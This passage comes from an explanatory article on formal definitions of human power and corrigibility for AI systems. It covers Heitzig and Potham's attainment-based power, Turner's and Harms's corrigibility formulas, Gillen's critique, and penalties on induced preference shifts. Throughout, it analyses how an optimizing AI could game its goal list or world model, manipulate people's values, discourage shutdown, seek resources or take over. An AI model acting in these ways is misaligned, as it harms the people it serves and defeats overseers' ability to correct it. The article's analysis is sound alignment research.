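The measure's advantages over empowerment depend on its inputs. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice by a perfectly rational person, individual power is at least as high as empowerment if every outcome is a separate goal and ζ is 1. With those inputs, useless outcomes count as they do under empowerment. An assistant that plans with a fixed goal list can score well only by changing the world, whereas an optimizer that can influence the list can also score well by changing it.

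Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the list of goals leaves room for "misspecification and manipulation", since some goals come in many more versions than others. Because of the axiom that every goal counts alike, a goal listed in more versions gets more weight. Suppose a designer lists 100 meals as separate goals, along with ten goals about work and family. Making all the meals available gives 6.64 bits, while making all the other goals reachable gives 3.32. If the designer instead lists "have a meal" as one goal, making meals available gives 0 bits.

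Goals that already hold can hide a loss of power. For example, a person behind four locked doors might have a list of goals that includes the continued existence of each of a thousand distant stars. Those thousand goals all hold, so the person's power is measured as 9.97 bits. Opening the doors would put four more goals within reach but add only 0.006 bits, which gives the assistant almost no reason to open them. The protection for the weakest people also fails, because this prisoner appears to have more power than most people with a realistic list.

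This kind of manipulation can happen even if the assistant isn't scheming against anyone. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list of goals from what language models have learned about human goals. If the process that trains the assistant can also adjust the model that supplies the list, training may lead that model to split easy goals into many versions, because that is the easiest way to raise the score.

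One fix is to derive the list automatically by making every possible state a goal, or every possible history when different histories can lead to the same state. The designer could then no longer choose a flattering list. But a list of complete states favours the toggle board over the doors, as the previous section showed, and so does a list of histories. With no mistakes and no discount, seven working switches allow 585 histories of up to three steps, including the one in which nothing has happened yet, or 9.19 bits. The four doors allow 28, or 4.81 bits. The designer would still have to decide how finely the world model divides up states, and a finer division would create more goals.

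Another option is to weight goals by how likely people are to have them. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the assistant could update these weights as it learns about a person. Weighting goals would reduce the credit for those involving distant stars or surplus meals, but the assistant would have to form beliefs about people's goals, which the measure was supposed to avoid.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, also warn that a robot maximizing attainment-based power can game the choice of its goal list. In November 2026 they announced a companion manuscript about this failure and an "architectural repair" for it, but the manuscript had apparently not appeared by early December.

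### Flattering models of people and the world

As with the control panel in the previous section, a model that overestimates people raises the score. If the model gives the person in the menu example a β of 5 instead of 3, the assistant offers 147 options and calculates that the person has 5.2 bits of power. With their actual β of 3, they would get what they want 12 percent of the time and have 1.1 bits, less than half of what 19 options would give them.

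Heitzig and Potham allow β to depend on the person's situation, which gives the assistant a reason to help people think clearly. As one way to estimate β, they cite research that classifies mental workload from brain recordings. But the assistant would have just as much reason to steer people into situations where the estimate is too high.

Some models of behaviour allow more than one prediction of what a person will do. Heitzig and Potham describe a person who can either stay in a rewarding state or leave it for good. Staying is worth more if the person will keep choosing well later, so optimistic and pessimistic predictions can both be self-fulfilling. For some values of β, the equations have three solutions, and an optimizer free to choose among them could pick the one with the highest score. The 2026 version avoids the problem by assuming that no state recurs.

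How the world model treats endings can distort the score. Each moment adds a positive term to the sum inside L, and a larger sum means a lower score. If one person has 2 bits of power for a very long time, with γᵣ = 0.99 and the other parameters at 1, the sum approaches 25 and L is about −4.6. If everything ends immediately in a state that satisfies a single goal, the sum is 1 and L is 0, so the assistant would choose the ending. Treating the final state as if it continued for as long as the alternative prevents this, because the ending's sum then approaches 100 and its L falls to about −6.6. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use this convention when an interaction ends early.

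The list of people creates a similar problem. One person with 2 bits of power gives P = 2, but two people with 2 bits each give P = 1, because every additional person with limited power lowers P. Removing someone from the list therefore raises P without helping anyone, and removing the weakest person raises it most. The formulas treat the population as fixed, and Heitzig and Potham expect difficulties in deciding who counts as human.

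Both papers warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate world models and lead to "wishful thinking", especially about how people behave. The 2026 paper extends this warning to the choice of goals. Both papers call for "thorough, independent red-teaming", in which outsiders try to make the whole approach fail, including its world model.

Preventing the assistant from changing the models or the goal list would block the most direct forms of gaming. The door experiment fixed the model of the person before the assistant began to learn. In a deployed assistant, however, that model would need updates, and some of the new data would come from people whose behaviour the assistant had already influenced. If the assistant offered people only simple choices, they would make few mistakes, and the updated model might assign them a higher β than they would show in harder situations.

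## Corrigibility defined as the principal's power

Like empowerment, attainment-based power gives no special weight to a person's ability to stop or correct the assistant. Some researchers have therefore tried to define corrigibility as a form of power, so that an assistant scores well only if its principal can correct it.

### Control over the assistant's policy

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, applied channel capacity to the link between a person and an AI. The measure in Turner's *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility* (2021) is

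max over p(π_H) of I(π_H; π_AI at a later time n),

given the current state and the AI's current policy. Here π_H is the person's policy, and the maximum ranges over all the policies that the person could think of and carry out. If a person can install any of four policies in the AI, the score is 2 bits. If the AI disables the terminal that accepts new policies, its own policy is the only one left and the score is 0. An AI that merely copies the person's movements, jumping left when they jump left, gets little credit, because its policy stays the same.

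This definition is empowerment with different variables, and it has many of the same gaps. An AI that installs the opposite of every policy the person requests scores as well as one that installs the requested policy, just as swapping the wires of the drinks machine left goal revelation unchanged. Turner points out that the score is also high if the AI kills the person just before changing its policy as they asked.

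One reader of the post imagined 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. A free choice among the bad ones would be worth about 166 bits, and among the good ones only about 100. Another reader observed that the maximum includes things no one would ever do, so an AI that takes orders only from people who enter its torture chamber could score highly. An AI could also score highly by accepting changes only to its behavior in situations that never arise. Turner replied that the post offers a measurement, not a solution, and the post's conclusion warns that a smart AI could not safely optimize the measure.

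### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers introduced the term "corrigibility" to AI safety in 2015. In 2024 he published a series of essays, beginning with *0. CAST*, proposing a plan called Corrigibility as Singular Target. He argues that developers who insist on building very capable AI should train it for corrigibility alone rather than a mixture of goals. He describes a corrigible AI as one that reliably empowers its principal to fix flaws in its structure, thoughts and actions, including their consequences.

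Mixing goals causes trouble even in simple cases. Suppose an AI gets 100 points for shutting down if someone presses a stop button, and otherwise one point for each paperclip it makes. It will shut down once someone presses the button. Before then, it gains by encasing the button in concrete if it can make a million paperclips, or by pressing the button itself if it can make only ten. The MIRI researchers tried adjusting the points so that the AI would be indifferent between the two outcomes. As Harms explains in Shapira's *AI Corrigibility Debate* (2025), an indifferent AI has no reason to build its indifference into a successor. It also has no reason to repair a broken button.

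Harms compares this approach to growing an animal's organs separately and then stitching them together, when each organ needs the others to stay alive. He thinks willingness to shut down similarly needs the rest of corrigibility. An AI that cares only about keeping its principal in charge would repair its shutdown button. It would also make sure the principal could correct its successors, because an uncontrollable successor would take power away from the principal.

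*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) turned the idea into a research plan for large AI models. Potham is also Heitzig's co-author on attainment-based power. The model's single objective would be to empower its principal to guide, correct and control it. It would protect itself only as long as the principal wanted to keep it running, and acquire resources only when told to. If the principal told it to maximize a company's profits, it would ask about the time frame and the acceptable methods, and make sure the principal could change or cancel the order at any point.

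The paper includes examples for teaching a language model this concept. They use an invented word, "anapartistic", instead of "corrigibility", because models have learned to associate "corrigibility" with ethical reasoning and with balancing the interests of many people. In one example, an AI finds a refrigerator door open, closes it and tells the principal. This counts as correct behaviour because the principal can warm the food later but cannot unspoil it. In another, the principal tells the AI to throw away everything in the pantry, and it gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. This counts as a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the principal's power. An AI that refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust also fails.

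The moral judgement therefore has to come from the principal. Potham and Harms want certification for principals, audits, and technical limits that block some harmful actions even if the principal orders them. Those limits would have to work from outside the model, because a model that enforced them itself would have a second goal.

The paper reports no experiments, but it proposes testing several training methods on models with 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Most of the methods rely on examples or on human or AI feedback. The method most exposed to specification gaming is reinforcement learning with a mathematical measure of corrigibility as the reward. Harms had proposed such a measure in 2024 but warned that it was certainly wrong. He thought it would be better to train a model to imitate carefully chosen examples than to reward it using an approximation of his formula.

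### A formula for power over outcomes

Harms starts with a causal diagram. The *environment*, which includes the AI, affects everything else. A person's *values* affect their *actions*, which affect the *outcome*. Values can also affect the outcome by other routes, such as a facial expression that reveals what someone wants before they ask for it.

Under this definition, a person's power is how much better things go, by their own values, when they act on those values than when they act on values drawn at random. Harms first tried comparing the person's action with doing nothing. But an AI could then infer what someone wanted from their body language, wait for them to make any movement, and rearrange the world to suit them. The person would seem very powerful, even though any other movement would have had the same effect.

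The final version separates the action from everything else that reveals a person's values. Draw two sets of values, v and w, independently from a fixed distribution Q. Write a(v) for the action of someone with values v, and d(w, a) for the outcome when someone with values w takes action a. Then

power = E[v(d(w, a(v)))] − E[v(d(w, a(w)))].

Both terms measure the outcome's value according to v, and in both the person's actual values are w. In the first term, the person does what someone with values v would do, as if by mistake. In the second, they act on their own values, which are unrelated to v. If the AI ignores the action and responds only to the person's face, or treats everyone alike, the two terms are equal and the power is zero.

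Harms illustrates this with Queen Alice, whose servants bring her meals. On a scale from −100 to 100, she values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite 90 percent of the time and each of the others 5 percent of the time. For the comparison, Q gives each food a random value on the same scale, so each food is equally likely to be the favourite.

Suppose the servants bring what she orders 70 percent of the time and each of the other foods 15 percent of the time. Alice then gets pizza with probability

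0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.645,

and cake and broccoli with probability 0.1775 each. By her values, the average meal is worth 44.5. If her orders came from random values, each food would be equally likely, and the average would be (80 + 10 − 50)/3, or 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31 points.

| What happens | First term | Second term | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servants obey 70% of the time | 44.5 | 13.3 | 31.2 |
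| Servants always obey | 70 | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Servants read body language and ignore orders | 13.3 | 13.3 | 0 |
| Servants always obey, but an AI makes everyone order pizza | 80 | 80 | 0 |

The servants who read her body language bring her pizza every day. That is worth 80 to her, more than the 70 she gets from perfectly obedient servants, who also carry out her occasional mistaken orders. She still has no power, because nothing she says makes a difference. Attainment-based power could give these servants the maximum score if the model of the person included body language, since people with each goal would get what they wanted. Under Harms's formula, an AI gains nothing from acting on what it thinks people want unless their actions also make a difference.

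The last row is a reply to a reader who asked why the AI wouldn't manipulate people into giving orders that are easy to fill. If everyone orders pizza regardless of what they want, their orders no longer depend on their values, so the two terms are the same. Alice's love of pizza does not raise the score.

One drawback of ruling out mind-reading so strictly is that a nurse who notices that a patient is in pain and brings a painkiller unasked gets no credit for the relief itself, though the formula does reward the nurse for putting the call button within reach.

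### The choice of values to compare with

Q has to be fixed in advance. Suppose there are two dishes, soup and salad, and everyone values one at 1 and the other at 0. If a person were 99 percent likely to prefer soup, and an obedient AI used that person's actual probabilities in place of Q, the power score would be about 0.02, because a second preference drawn from the same probabilities would nearly always be for soup too. If the AI made the person equally likely to prefer either dish, the score would rise to 0.5. To remove this incentive to make people's values more random, Harms proposed a distribution that gives more weight to simpler values and does not change with what the AI does.

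To score an AI's policy, Harms takes the power the principal can expect under that policy, subtracts what they would have under the null policy, and multiplies the result by a factor that falls if the AI changes the principal's values. In a simple version of the stop-button problem, this score gives the right behaviour. The AI shuts down when the principal tells it to. Until then it stays on, even if it is nearly certain the principal wants it off, because shutting down early would leave it unable to carry out any other order. While it waits, it has a reason to help the principal express what they want.

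The result is worse when the principal gives orders over a long period. Harms's first extension averages the score over all moments and counts each equally. An early order to turn everything into paperclips therefore keeps its force no matter how often the principal takes it back. The AI also has much less reason to obey an order to shut down, because doing so would deprive the principal of an obedient AI at every later moment. Evidence that the principal will never want the AI again does not change this, because the formula draws the principal's future values from Q. Harms suggested giving much more weight to the present moment, but did not settle how.

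### The reward for ruin

In 2025 Harms announced that the formula had a much more serious flaw. It rewards an AI for ruining the world whenever people act on their own values, as they nearly always do.

In the two-dish example, each dish is the favourite of half the people in Q, and a third outcome, ruin, is worth −10 to everyone. The AI can see a person's values as well as their order. An obedient AI serves whatever the person orders. Another AI serves the order only if it doesn't match the person's values, and otherwise causes ruin.

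In half of all pairs, v and w are the same, so the two terms describe the same event and cancel, however bad it is. In the other half, the first term describes a person whose order does not match their values. Both AIs carry out the order, which is worth 1 by v. The second term describes a person whose order matches their values. The obedient AI carries it out, which is worth 0 by v, while the other AI causes ruin, worth −10. The formula subtracts this term, so the ruin adds 10 points.

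| The AI's policy | v and w the same | v and w different | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always obey | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0.5 |
| Obey on a mismatch, ruin on a match | −10 − (−10) = 0 | 1 − (−10) = 11 | 5.5 |

The second policy scores eleven times as high. Yet it gives ruin to any real person who orders what they want, such as someone who likes soup and orders soup. The formula rewards obedience to a person acting on someone else's values, which hardly ever happens. Making ruin worse raises the second policy's score further, to 50.5 if ruin were worth −100. Harms concluded that such an AI would resist correction, take over the Earth and look for outcomes that are terrible by most possible values.

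He had overlooked this because the AI sees only w in the second term, so it cannot aim specifically for what is worst by v. But it doesn't need to if some outcomes are bad by almost any values. He found the flaw when a reader asked him to work through a small example. No earlier reader seems to have noticed it, and nobody else at MIRI had seriously checked the mathematics.

Taking away the AI's ability to read values would not be enough. Harms had already noted in 2024, with some concern, that an AI could raise the score by making each person's ideal world look terrible to people with other values. It could, for example, serve soup to anyone who orders it and destroy all the salad in the world, and do the reverse for anyone who orders salad. The outcome is still worth 1 to a soup lover who does not care about salad, but it might be worth −10 to a salad lover. The first term is then 1, the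 second averages −4.5, and the score is again 5.5. The AI needs to see only the order to do this, not the person's values.

### The repairs

Harms considered two changes to the formula. The simpler one drops the second term and keeps

E[v(d(w, a(v)))].

The other change keeps the subtraction but draws a third set of values, u, so that the second term becomes E[v(d(u, a(w)))]. The person's values are then unrelated to the person's order in both terms, so the AI gains nothing by checking whether they match. One reader of Harms suggested a third change, subtracting only half of the second term. That reader expected it to prevent the ruin but not to stop the AI from accumulating resources and handing them to the user.

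The table applies each version to the two-dish example.

| Formula | Always obey | Ruin on a match | Obey and destroy the other dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Without the second term | 1 | −4.5 | 1 |
| With a third set of values | 0.5 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| With half the second term | 0.75 | 0.5 | 3.25 |

In this example, all three changes make ruin on a match score lower than obedience, but halving works only because there are two kinds of people. With three equally common favourites, ruin on a match scores 2.33 and obedience 0.83, because the ruin occurs in a third of the cases in the first term but in all of them in the second. The third set of values also leaves the AI with a strong incentive to destroy the other dish. Harms objected that this version still contains the minus sign, is more complicated, and does not seem to capture what power means.

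Dropping the second term removes the reward for harm, but the score then no longer measures power. If the AI could put both dishes on every table, it would score 1 without listening to anyone, while the original formula would give it 0. Harms was more worried about unclear orders. When an action does not reveal what the person wants, the AI does best by serving typical values, and most values benefit from resources. If the person mumbles, guessing between soup and salad is worth 0.5 on average. Buying up all the food in town might be worth 0.9 whichever dish the person wants, because the AI could make either one later. The AI would still have a reason to help the person speak clearly, but it might take control of a great deal while it waited.

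Harms discarded the formula and keeps it only as a warning. He concluded that people should not trust his mathematics, and should be extremely careful about subtracting any term that stands for what humans value. He still favours corrigibility as an aim because he thinks it is simpler than human values and gives developers a better chance of recovering from a near miss. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that interviewed him, describes corrigibility as his main research agenda.

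The flaw in the formula does not refute the aim, since an AI trained on examples of corrigible behaviour would never receive this reward. But it leaves the aim without a precise definition, so developers have to rely on their own judgement to decide whether a model has become corrigible or only behaves that way in the situations they tested.

### Gillen's doubts about the wider plan

Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, thinks this judgement would fail. He agrees with Harms that corrigibility would be a good property to have. His objections concern how developers would achieve it, and they would apply even if the formula were correct.

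Harms's plan depends on a nearly corrigible AI helping its developers correct it. In Shapira's debate, he compares two AIs that developers have trained slightly wrong. The first was supposed to want only to switch itself off, but wants never to be switched on again, so it takes over the world to prevent that. The second was supposed to be corrigible and nearly is. It might notice that a certain kind of message would make it dangerous and tell its developers, who could then fix it. Repeated fixes of this kind would gradually make it fully corrigible. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had earlier described such a process as a *basin of attraction*, by analogy with a ball that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts.

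Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, compares the plan to building a new kind of cargo ship when the only place to test it is a lake. The builders can find and fix leaks there, but no test on the lake is as severe as the ocean storm the ship must survive after ten years of wear. They can succeed only if they understand how the ocean differs and work out how strong each part needs to be. For an AI, the storm is the situation after it has helped with ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself, and thought hard about why it does what it does. Once developers have fixed every flaw that shows up in testing, they learn nothing from further tests about the flaws that will appear later.

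Gillen thinks current training methods make this worse. The easiest way to remove bad behaviour is to train the model on examples of it. The behaviour then disappears, but developers cannot tell whether they have removed its cause or only taught the model to pass the test. If they have only taught it to pass, they have also lost the evidence of the underlying problem. Gillen gives examples from human psychology of flaws that could stay hidden. A person can have a wish they never think about until it becomes achievable, or good habits they drop once they examine them.

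Gillen thinks this path will almost certainly fail. He bases this estimate on imagining many designs that would pass every available test and still go wrong later. He acknowledges that this method can exaggerate the risk, because someone looking for flaws can always invent far-fetched ones. It can also understate the risk by missing flaws nobody thought of. One reader asked why an AI could not flag its problems as they began to appear. Gillen granted that it sometimes could, but thinks most such changes happen too quickly, as when someone notices a habit is working against them and immediately stops endorsing it.

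He also argues that Harms's version omits a part of MIRI's original idea, that the AI understands it may itself be flawed. Under Harms's plan, the AI refrains from "fixing" its next version to suit itself only because the principal does not want it to. The AI therefore has a strong incentive to let the principal make certain mistakes, or to encourage them. To prevent this, the plan relies on the AI's aversion to manipulating people.

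Harms hopes that training will find corrigibility because it is a single idea from which honesty, obedience and caution all follow. In the debate, Gillen replied that it must be simple for the training process, and that what is simple for people may not be simple for the training process. Harms answered that simplicity is relative. He said that corrigibility is much simpler than moral philosophy or a long list of desirable traits, and that any simpler goal, such as making as many diamonds as possible, would be fatal. It is not yet known whether corrigibility is simple enough.

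Harms conceded the point about the basin of attraction. The ball in the metaphor rolls by itself, but an AI would improve only through engineers' work, and a small change to a model's parameters need not make a small change in its behaviour. He now expects that, without a much better theory of how such minds work, developers will lose the ability to see flaws long before the AI is reliably corrigible. He still thinks corrigibility is the least bad target. Gillen also prefers it to training an AI on human values because, if achieved, it would leave more room for error. However, he thinks the choice makes no difference with current methods.

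Harms and Gillen therefore disagree less in practice than they seem to. Harms opposes building superintelligence now. He puts the danger above 80 percent if development continues as it is, and says that persuading every AI company to adopt his plan would not change that estimate. To test one of his assumptions, he proposes asking many people or AI models what a perfectly corrigible AI would do in a range of situations. Close agreement would be evidence that corrigibility is a single, simple idea. It would not answer Gillen's main objection, because a model can predict what a corrigible AI would do without being corrigible itself.

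## Changing what the person wants

Harms's plan relies on the AI being averse to manipulating people, but his formula for power doesn't produce that aversion. He notes that an AI that maximized empowerment alone would reshape its principal's values entirely if that gave the principal more power. The other measures don't produce the aversion either. Giving the person new goals raises the score directly under some of them, and under the rest only when the person's present goals are an obstacle to something else.

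### When new goals raise the score

If the reference distribution in Harms's formula is the person's actual one, an obedient AI gains by making their tastes less predictable, as in the example of soup and salad. The incentive reverses if the person gets the opposite of what they ask for. If a kitchen always serves the dish the person did not order, and they prefer soup with probability p, their power is −2p(1 − p). An AI that could not fix the kitchen could still raise this to 0 by making the person always want the same dish.

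Effective empowerment can also rise when a person's wishes become more varied. If an assistant gave the person who always takes the north door a taste for novelty, so that they used all four doors equally often, their score would rise from 0 to 2 bits even if the assistant unlocked nothing.

The incentive to change what the person wants is most direct when attainment-based power weights each goal by a forecast of how likely the person is to have that goal. Heitzig and Potham see this option as a middle ground between their assistant and one that infers what people want.

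Suppose a person might want to learn either the violin or the ukulele. They have a 30 percent chance of mastering the violin and a 90 percent chance of mastering the ukulele, and the assistant thinks it 80 percent likely that they want the violin. With ζ = 2, the weighted average is

0.8 × 0.3² + 0.2 × 0.9² = 0.234,

and its logarithm is −2.10 bits. The highest possible score is 0, for a person certain to attain whatever they want.

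| What the assistant does | Chance of mastering the violin | Forecast that they want the violin | Score (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 80% | −2.10 |
| Finds a better violin teacher | 60% | 80% | −1.15 |
| Talks them into the ukulele | 30% | 10% | −0.44 |

The assistant gets a smaller reward for doubling the person's chance of mastering the violin than for talking them out of wanting to. To get the same reward by teaching, it would have to raise the chance to 85 percent. The assistant could also leave the person's wishes alone and change only the evidence of them, for example by keeping a ukulele within reach so that the person picks it up more often.

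Heitzig and Potham propose adjusting how fast the forecast learns and unlearns. Slower learning would delay the reward for steering people, but an assistant that plans far ahead could wait. A more confident forecast increases the reward. If the assistant is certain that the person wants the violin and can make itself equally certain that they want the ukulele, the score rises by 3.17 bits.

### When the goal does not enter the score

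Standard empowerment, the unweighted sum over all goals, and Harms's formula with a fixed reference distribution do not use the person's real values. Talking someone out of playing the violin therefore neither raises nor lowers the score in itself.

The assistant is no longer indifferent to the person's goals when they stand in the way of a higher score, because it then has an incentive to change them. Imagine a farmer who could attain five goals on his farm and 40 in the city, which give 2.32 and 5.32 bits. He refuses to move because he loves the farm, but staying there counts as just one of the five goals. If the assistant can predict his refusal, his love of the farm is mainly an obstacle to its plans. The assistant gains 3 bits if it wears down that attachment until he agrees to go.

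A person's wish to stop the assistant can be an obstacle too. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who has more power with a robot's help than without it and who may press a button to pause the robot. The robot usually keeps the button working, unless it expects the person to press it too often or its help makes too much difference to their power. Their analysis treats the probability of a pause as fixed, but a robot that could lower it would raise the person's average power. Suppose the person has 5 bits of power with help and 2 without, and pauses the robot half the time, for an average of 3.5 bits. If the robot leaves the button working but persuades the person to want to press it less, so that they pause it only a tenth of the time, the average rises to 4.7 bits.

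None of these measures gives weight to a goal just because the person has it now. Even the forecast-weighted version counts a goal only for as long as the assistant expects the person to have it.

### The trouble with protecting present goals

One could instead judge everything by the person's initial goals. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines this option with a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI's actions can influence it.

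In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who then rates each further exposure at +100. An AI that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Over ten steps, his ratings total 800. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained for long-term engagement come close to this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

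Judging the AI by Bob's initial preferences protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it gives the AI an incentive to keep him one, even though he would otherwise lose interest. The paper calls this "reward lock-in". Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a client's preferences while he endorsed unhealthy habits of thought would keep encouraging those habits, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

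We cannot tell from the numbers alone which standard is right. The researchers kept the mathematics of Bob's case and changed the story so that the influence seemed desirable. A student who dislikes the first concert and loves the later ones could have the same ratings as Bob, so a formula based only on ratings cannot distinguish a musical education from indoctrination.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways to decide which preferences count. Each one either permitted influence that seems undesirable or was too cautious to be practical. One cautious rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction according to every reward function the person might come to have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) object in *Constructive Alignment* that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably often recommend doing nothing.

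### A price on changed values

Harms tried to discourage manipulation without deciding which values are best. His score for an AI's policy π is

empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)).

Empowerment here is how much more power the principal has than under the null policy π₀. The second factor compares the probability distribution over the principal's possible values V under the AI's policy and under π₀. It is 1 if the two distributions are the same and approaches 0 as they diverge. One version is e^(−D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions.

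This factor penalizes changing the principal's values but doesn't forbid it. Suppose one policy gives an empowerment of 20 and leaves the principal's values unchanged, while another gives 60 but changes them enough to lower the similarity to 0.5. The scores are 20 and 30, so the AI chooses the policy that changes the principal's values. With the version above, a similarity of 0.5 could mean that the chance of the principal preferring soup to salad fell from 90 to about 42 percent.

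Harms multiplied empowerment by value similarity because he did not know how much value change a given gain in power should justify. But multiplication also sets a trade-off between them, since halving the similarity still raises the score if empowerment more than doubles. The penalty for changing values is weakest when the AI can hardly help the principal honestly. If the best honest policy gives an empowerment of 1, a manipulative policy that gives 60 scores higher at any similarity above 1/60.

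The penalty also depends on how sure the AI is about the principal's values, and it is strict only when the AI already knows them. If the AI thinks the principal is 60 percent likely to prefer soup, reversing the preference, whatever it is, lowers that probability to 40 percent. The similarity is still 0.92. If the probability starts at 50 percent, there is no penalty for the reversal. If it starts at 99.9 percent, the similarity falls to about 0.001.

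A flat ban on manipulation would be hard to apply. In an earlier sketch, Harms subtracted 200 points for any manipulation. But almost every action has some small chance of changing a person's values, so the AI would lose the points whatever it did.

### What the comparison with inaction gets wrong

The similarity factor penalizes good changes along with bad ones. Harms admits that it would discourage an AI from talking to its principal about the history of philosophy, because the conversation might change the principal's values. The factor could also reward the AI for making the principal forget the conversation afterward. If the conversation had lowered the similarity to 0.8, forgetting it would bring the factor back to 1 and raise the score by 25%.

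A reader of Harms's essay pointed out that the factor also discourages the AI from protecting its principal against other manipulators. If propaganda would have changed the principal's values while the AI did nothing, those changed values become the standard. Protecting the principal then counts as interference, possibly even when the principal asked for protection. Harms replied that the problem was worse, because the AI could not even let the principal use a general tool, such as a fortress, to keep the propagandists out. In the extreme case, it might manipulate the principal on the propagandists' behalf.

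Comparisons over long periods cause another problem. People would probably switch off an AI that never did anything and build a new one. If the new AI would change people's values over the years, the existing AI would have a reason to make the same changes.

Harms's answer was to compare values over one short step. He imagines an AI that has a one in 10³⁰ chance each minute of doing nothing for that minute. The standard is then what the principal would value if the AI did nothing for a minute, which is roughly what they value now. The AI could build a fortress on request, because one minute without its help would hardly change what the principal values.

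This solves most of the problem with outside manipulators, but it penalizes slow manipulation only slightly. If the AI's influence lowers the similarity to 0.999 each minute, the AI loses only 0.1 percent of its score at each decision. The next comparison starts from the person as already changed, so a few thousand such minutes could leave little of their original values. Harms also considered a milder penalty that extended into the past and future. That would catch more of the drift, but would bring back some of the difficulties of comparing over a long period.

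### Budgets for influence

Another reader suggested that each instruction should allow the AI a limited amount of influence over the person. If someone asked to learn about philosophy, for example, the AI would consider the simple ways to do so and avoid those with an unusually large effect on the person's values. It would also avoid going out of its way to stop the person from changing their mind. If it was unsure how much influence the person wanted, it would ask.

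Harms thought the idea promising but saw a loophole. If a propagandist rewards any AI that gives its principal certain values, an AI could teach philosophy with an ordinary amount of influence and use all of it to promote those values. The budget limits how much the AI influences the person, but not in which direction or for whose benefit.

Kanwal and Tran turn a similar idea into a formal constraint. Let θ_t stand for the person's preferences at time t. They measure the AI's influence as

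Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t | π], E[θ_t | π₀]),

the distance between the preferences expected under the AI's policy and under a baseline policy. The policy is acceptable only if Δ(t) never exceeds a cap δ and its sum over the whole period stays within a budget B. Unlike Harms's factor, this is a real limit, and no gain in empowerment can buy more influence. The baseline also need not be inaction. For a teaching assistant it could be a human tutor, which would allow students to change their minds as much as they do in an ordinary class.

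The limit also has two flaws. Because the formula compares expected preferences, opposite changes can cancel out. If an assistant is equally likely to turn an undecided voter into a fervent supporter or a fervent opponent of a cause, the average may not change. The budget also counts a lasting change at every step, so a lesson that permanently shifts someone's tastes by 0.1 uses up a budget of 5 in 50 steps. After that, the assistant can stay within the budget only by returning the person to the baseline, which again gives it a reason to undo what they learned.

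Kanwal and Tran combine this limit with other constraints. One requires that the person, looking back at the end, does not regret what happened. On its own, this would allow a successful conversion, since Bob has no regrets once he is a conspiracy theorist. The influence budget is meant to prevent such cases, and the regret constraint may catch harmful changes small enough to fit the budget. Another constraint has the AI favour policies that keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want.

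They describe their framework as a sketch and leave the distance measure, the baseline and the limits for others to choose. They acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when a person's preferences are already changing in a harmful way, as in addiction. Preferences are also hard to measure, because how people are asked about them can change their answers. For example, people are more willing to accept a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate.

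### A penalty tested on simulated users

At least one study has tested a penalty on changed preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues simulated users whose tastes shifted in response to what a recommender system showed them. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, which gave the system a reason to push everyone towards those tastes.

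The remedy was to score each item a user chose by the user's current preferences, by their initial preferences, and by the "natural" preferences they would have developed with a random recommender. The penalized system maximized the sum of the three scores. The table gives average totals over ten-step runs.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
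| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The ordinary long-term system got the most engagement, but its recommendations had slightly negative value when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by 30 percent and kept users' tastes much closer to where they started. The penalized systems' higher sum is weak evidence that users were better off, since those systems were trained to maximize it. The drop in engagement is more informative because it shows how much of the original engagement depended on changing what users wanted.

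A real company could not observe its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. Training with this model worked nearly as well, with a sum of 15.52. The model ranked the systems correctly, but it overestimated the manipulative one, which was trained on it without the penalty, at 7.17 instead of the true 3.36. An assistant optimized more strongly might learn to exploit such errors.

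A large enough gain in engagement can outweigh this penalty for losses on the other two terms. The penalty depends on whether the user would have valued the same items if their tastes had not changed, not on how far their tastes moved. The method uses two comparisons because each has a flaw. Judging by initial preferences alone would favour keeping people as they are, and a random feed only roughly approximates having no recommender. Carroll and colleagues expect their method to penalize some harmless changes, and they tested it only in simulation.

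### Removing the incentive

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving an AI no credit for results it achieves by changing a person's preferences, rather than penalizing the changes themselves. The paper calls preferences a *delicate* part of the world because designers can't easily specify which preferences are good and an AI could do harm by deliberately influencing them.

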